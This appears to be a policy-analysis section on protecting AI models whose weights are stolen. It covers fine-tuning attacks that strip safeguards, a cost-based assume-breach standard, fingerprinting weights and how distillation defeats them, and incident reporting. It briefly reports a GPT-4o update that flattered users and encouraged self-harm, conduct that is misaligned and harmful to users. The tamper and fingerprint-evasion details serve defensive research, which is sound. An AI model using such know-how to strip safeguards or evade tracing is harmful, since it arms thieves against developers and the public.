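### Measuring harm throughout an attack

Many tests compare a model before and after an attack and ignore what happens in between. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, check the model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. Each time, they calculate

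score(*t*) = safety(*t*) × capability(*t*).

Safety is the share of WMDP-Bio questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average score on three general tests. The overall result is in effect the average of this score over the attack.

For example, suppose two models both start with a safety of 0.75, fall to 0.35 under attack, and keep a capability of 0.6 throughout. One falls after 400 steps and the other after 50. Their final states are identical, but their averages are

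0.6 × (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.35) ≈ 0.40

for the first and

0.6 × (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.35) ≈ 0.23

for the second.

Dahlgren and Muhamed tested 11 small models. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, which had no special defence, scored highest at 0.358. Llama 3.1 8B, also undefended, scored 0.316. Three defended versions of the closely related Llama 3 8B scored 0.321 with LAT, 0.297 with RR and 0.145 with TAR. The TAR model's average safety was 0.917, which means it answered about 8% of the dangerous questions correctly. Guessing would get 25%, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers.

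This score suits someone who wants an open-weight model that stays safe and useful. It is less suitable for judging what a thief could gain. A developer who expects theft would be glad to see the attacked model break, but the score counts that against the defence. A thief can also save copies during training and keep the best one. The more relevant quantity is

worst harm = the highest harm(*t*) while capability(*t*) is at least 90% of its starting value.

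Suppose a model starts with a capability of 0.60 and an attack goes as follows.

| Step | Harm | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

A test at the end would report a harm of 0.10 and a ruined model, but the thief would keep the copy from step 200, which has a harm of 0.70 and almost all of its ability. Hossain and colleagues applied a similar 10% limit when they searched for the most damaging attacks. The exact limit matters because a thief might accept a bigger loss of general ability in return for help with one dangerous task.

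### A candidate standard

Nobody has adopted a complete assume-breach standard for AI models. The following candidate is a synthesis of the tests and rules described so far, with some additions:

1. The developer names the attacker it is preparing for and that attacker's budget.
2. Outside testers who know how the defence works attack the real weights.
3. The testers measure harm throughout each attack and report the worst usable copy.
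4. Recovering the dangerous ability must cost more than the attacker can afford, or at least as much as getting it elsewhere.
5. The required cost includes a margin for falling prices and for attacks that the testers missed.
6. If a model fails, the developer gets no credit for its safeguards when deciding whether to keep or release it.

Tse and colleagues describe four levels of attacker, from ordinary users with ready-made tools to organisations with resources comparable to a model developer's. Naming one attacker to plan for is hard because a team at a high level can strip a model of its safeguards and publish the result for people at the lowest level to download. The standard should therefore assume the budget of the richest attacker who might share the stripped model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also makes identifying likely attackers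 part of pre-release work.

Outside testers are necessary because developers tend to overestimate their own defences. Casper and colleagues found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands of examples or more, while the best result confirmed by other teams was only several hundred steps. The EU Code suggests at least 20 business days for most model evaluations, which is a reasonable minimum, although someone who has stolen the weights can keep attacking the safeguards indefinitely.

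The fourth and fifth parts can be combined in one formula. Let *C* be the cost of the cheapest successful attack that the testers find, *B* the attacker's budget, and *Aₜ* the cost, *t* years from now, of getting the same ability without the stolen weights. If attacks get cheaper by a factor *f* each year, the model passes when

*C* ≥ *k* × *f*^*t* × min(*B*, *Aₜ*)

at every time *t* in the period that the developer wants to cover. The number *k* allows for cheaper attacks that nobody has found yet.

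Under this formula, gpt-oss would pass easily for most biological abilities, because other open-weight models already offered them and *Aₜ* was close to zero. But a model that passes could still be dangerous, so a complete standard would also need an absolute limit on harm.

The sixth part resembles a rule that Tse and colleagues propose for open releases. They would allow a full release only if the risk remained broadly acceptable after someone made an uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned version. They recommend restricted or staged access for riskier models, and suspending the release of the riskiest.

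A developer whose closed model failed the test would have similar choices. It could keep the weights behind security strong enough to stop the named attacker, or remove the dangerous ability and test the model again. If neither worked, it would have to stop development and delete the weights. The EU Code already forbids its signatories from proceeding with a model whose risks they judge unacceptable.

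### The standard applied to one model

Suppose a closed model has a trillion parameters, cost $100 million to train, and has a dangerous ability that no open-weight model shares. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by 6 to 12 months, so the developer decides that the safeguards should hold for one year. The attacker is a crime syndicate with $1 million.

For *f*, take the factor of 4.2 a year from the earlier estimate of falling training costs. For *k*, take 10. This choice is a judgement, but it has some basis in the evidence, since a higher learning rate alone cut one defence's recovery time from over 510 steps to about 66. Training a replacement would cost about $24 million by the end of the year, so the syndicate's budget is the lower of the two figures. The required cost is

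10 × 4.2 × $1 million = $42 million.

Suppose the outside testers break the safeguard after 10,000 steps, as long as any published safeguard has lasted. By the earlier estimate, that takes about $4,100 of computing, roughly a ten-thousandth of the required cost. The attacker may also have to pay for suitable training material. If that costs $200,000, about what the WMDP tests and datasets cost, the total is $204,100, still only about one two-hundredth of the required cost.

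| Attacker and budget | Required cost of recovery | Result at $4,100 | Result at $204,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur, $1,000 | $42,000 | Fails | Passes |
| Professional opportunist, $10,000 | $420,000 | Fails | Fails |
| Crime syndicate, $1 million | $42 million | Fails | Fails |

The single pass in the table would not last if a richer group published the stripped model, because the amateur would then pay nothing.

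A developer could not meet the standard against a state with $1 billion by changing the weights, because the state could train its own model for $100 million and, with *k* set to 10, the required cost would be far above that. The developer would have to rely on security at RAND's SL5 instead.

The test can also show that a safeguard fails much more easily than it can show that one holds. Testers could spend a few thousand dollars to prove that this safeguard fails. To confirm that another withstands $42 million of attacks, they might have to spend nearly half of what the model cost to train, and they would still have tried only some of the possible methods. A developer would more likely pass by showing that the model cannot do much harm even with its safeguards fully removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

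### Detecting and reporting a theft

A developer cannot respond to a theft it doesn't know about. The Code requires alerts when someone copies weights to a device outside the company's control, and its register of devices would show which copies existed. These measures detect only thefts that pass through monitored systems, and a capable intruder would try to disable the alerts first.

Reporting rules also differ in what triggers a report. Under the EU Code, a company has five days to send a first report after learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights. Under California's and New York's definitions, a theft must be reported only if it results in death or injury. By then, the thief might have had the weights for months, which others could have used to prepare. An assume-breach standard would require a report as soon as the developer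 had good reason to suspect a theft.

### Tracing copies by fingerprints in the weights

If a suspicious model appears online, its weights can show where it came from. Models trained independently have unrelated weights, while a stolen copy still resembles the original after moderate fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that use this resemblance to check whether two models have a common ancestor.

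A developer can also add a fingerprint. In a simple version, it makes a tiny change to each weight, up or down, in a secret pattern of plus and minus signs. To test a suspect model, it multiplies each weight by the matching sign and takes the average. Suppose a billion weights have a typical size of 0.02, and the developer changes each by 0.0001. In an unmarked model, the positive and negative terms nearly cancel, leaving an average of around

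0.02 ÷ √1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000006.

In the marked model, the average is about 0.0001, more than 150 times larger. Most changes from fine-tuning are unrelated to the secret pattern, so they largely cancel out too. If the developer gives each internal copy a different pattern, they can use the test to identify which copy leaked.

Thieves can make a stolen model harder to identify. Rearranging the weights would defeat the simple test until the developer matched them to the original. Distilling the model into a new one would remove the pattern completely, though the thief would have to pay for more training. Casper and colleagues report that even some of the more robust fingerprints remain vulnerable to distillation or to several changes combined.

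The developer also needs to see the suspect weights. If a thief only sells access to the model, the developer can look for a planted behaviour, such as an unusual answer to a secret prompt, but fine-tuning may have removed it. If a government runs the model in its own data centre, the developer has nothing to inspect. Searching public sites is also limited in practice, because mapping the ancestry of every model on Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons.

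### Warning people when recall is impossible

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could return everyone to the previous version because the model ran on its own servers. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss, which had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. OpenAI could stop offering gpt-oss, but could not remove the copies people had already made. Similarly, tracing one stolen copy of a model doesn't disable the others.

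The remaining option is to reduce what the thief can do with the model. A developer that has already tested a fully stripped version knows which abilities to warn about. It could ask companies that make DNA to tighten their checks on orders, or use its own copy to find software flaws and report them before the thief exploits them. It could also give data-centre operators the fingerprint, in case the thief rents their hardware. Tse and colleagues recommend shared systems for early warning and incident response, which would need to be in place before the theft to help much.

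Public warnings may also tell other criminals that the weights are available and what to look for. A developer might therefore have to warn governments and the most exposed companies first, and the public later.

### Putting the effort into preventing theft

Some people would spend the money on security rather than on safeguards that survive theft, and the figures strongly support them. SL4 is meant to stop most operations with budgets of up to $10 million, while breaking the best published safeguard in the weights of a large model might cost a few thousand dollars. Security also keeps every dangerous ability from thieves at once, including those nobody has thought to test. Anthropic's policy follows this approach and includes a plan for ambitious research into stopping the best-resourced attackers.

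Strong security slows research and excludes some people from it. For example, tight controls would limit how many scientists can access the weights to study a model's internal calculations. Security also does not protect models that developers choose to publish, and it stops protecting a model once someone has copied its weights and obtained any key needed to use them.

### Building safeguards fit for open release

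Casper and colleagues want researchers to develop safeguards for models that anyone can download. They list 16 unsolved technical problems, including how to filter data better, test against more kinds of tampering, and make fingerprints more durable. Any safeguard good enough for an open release would also help after a theft. Public testing would expose weaknesses before a thief found them.

Safeguards that still hold after the weights are stolen would preserve the advantages of open models. Tse and colleagues point out that hospitals and other organisations with sensitive data can run open models on their own premises, researchers can check developers' claims, and communities can adapt the models to languages that large companies neglect. Security teams can also run them on their own systems.

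However, the safeguards can also block legitimate uses. Filtering can make a model less helpful to a vaccine researcher, and some defences against fine-tuning prevent honest customers from adapting the model. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that private companies have limited incentives to develop these methods. They also doubt that tamper resistance can yet be a meaningful barrier, because even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

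### Strengthening society's defences

Governments and companies could also prepare society to withstand and recover from attacks that use AI. Tse and colleagues give the examples of mandatory checks on DNA orders, stronger cybersecurity, and teaching people to recognise false information. They argue that open-weight models can help defenders adapt, but that the overall risk falls only if defences improve faster than the models improve and attackers' access to them grows.

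Unlike a safeguard on a model, resilience works whichever model an attacker uses. Checks on DNA orders, for example, would hinder someone with a stolen model, an open-weight model or a textbook. Tse and colleagues factor resilience into their release decisions, so the same model might be acceptable in a well-prepared society but not in a poorly prepared one.

The burden of preparation falls on many people who had no part in building the model. Laboratories would wait longer for legitimate DNA orders, companies would have to fix software flaws faster, and governments would have to pay for vaccines they might never need. Preparation can also take years, while the next model may arrive in months. Some attacks may have no adequate defence at any reasonable price.

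### Not creating models whose theft would be intolerable

Not training the model is the only approach that would work against every thief, including a state with unlimited time. The candidate standard implies this approach if a model fails and the developer cannot secure it.

The main objection is that other developers might continue. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one company paused while others moved ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic does promise to delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. A binding rule for all frontier developers would answer the objection, but countries would have to agree on it and check that everyone complied.

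Stopping development would also give up anything the model could have contributed to medicine, science and defence against attacks, and would leave safety researchers without the most capable systems to study. A narrower rule would exclude only the dangerous knowledge and let the project continue. This is more promising for specialised biology than for hacking, which depends on ordinary programming skills. In either case, the developer would have to decide before training, when it can only forecast the finished model's abilities.
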